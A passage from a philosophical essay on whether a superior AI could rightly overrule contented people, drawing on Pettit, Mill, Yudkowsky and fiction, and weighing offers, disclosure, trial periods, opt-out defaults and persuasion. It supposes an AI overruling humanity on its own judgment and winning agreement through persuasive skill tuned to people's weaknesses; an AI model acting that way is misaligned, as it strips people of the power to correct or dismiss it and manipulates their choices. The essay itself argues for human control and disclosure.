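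Contented people may reply that they like the AI and want it to stay. Their wish matters, but it does not by itself end the domination, any more than a slave's affection for her master does. To end it, they would need a continuing power to correct or dismiss the AI, and enough information to use that power. If they had both and kept the AI anyway, they would be making a choice about their own lives, and a critic who thought they chose badly would again be judging how they choose to live.

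On Pettit's view, power can dominate people without anyone using it, so an AI that could overrule humanity would be a problem as soon as someone switched it on, even if it never interfered. This consequence is awkward for both perfectionists and anti-paternalists. A promise of restraint would help only if people had some way to enforce it.

### Short of overruling

An AI that thought people were missing something could start by offering it to them. In the example, there is no penalty for overruling people if they are free to refuse the offer, and if they refuse, they keep the future worth 0.55 that they already had. The offer is therefore worth trying if it has any chance of success and making it does no harm.

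The AI could tell people what it thinks they lack, how confident it is, and how it has already influenced them. Disclosure matters because, as Laukkonen and colleagues warn, systems meant to promote flourishing may contain hidden beliefs about how to live, push people towards a narrow set of values and present the pushing as kindness. Yudkowsky's fear that people would stop thinking for themselves is a reasonable argument for silence if the AI intends only to stay in the background, but a bad one if it intends to act. Disclosure can still do harm, since people who learn that a superior intelligence finds their lives poor may lose their contentment and gain nothing.

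**Trial periods** would let people find out for themselves. Williamson's humanoids also offer a free trial, but the other businesses close while the households of Two Rivers try them out, so by the end nobody has anything to go back to. A fair trial would have to keep the old way of life running. Like Mill's method, it would also have to deal with changes in taste. Asking volunteers before, during and after the trial, and having people rather than the AI interpret the answers, would reduce this difficulty but not remove it.

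A lasting alternative puts less pressure on people than a trial because nobody has to decide by a deadline. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested that the aliens could switch off human pain by default but let each person switch it back on. This would spare children pain they had not agreed to, and adults who thought pain belonged in a human life could have it back. An AI could similarly keep a contented society as it was while guaranteeing everyone a place to live differently. Whoever chose the default would still influence most people, since many never change one, and the guarantee would be worth little if the AI could withdraw it.

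Between equals, persuasion is usually the most respectful option. But if an AI were so much better at arguing than any human that it could win people over to almost anything, their agreement to a change would reflect the AI's skill more than the merits of the change.

One could test whether people are responding to the AI's arguments or only to its skill at persuasion by having it argue for change with one group of volunteers and for staying put with another. If 80 per cent of each group came to agree with it, their agreement would be almost no evidence for either view. If 80 per cent accepted the case for change and only 20 per cent the case for staying put, the arguments themselves would seem to matter. The AI could also publish a single case in writing, instead of talking to each person in private and adapting what it says to her weaknesses. It would lose much of its advantage, but neighbours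 could then discuss the same argument, and contented people could write a reply.
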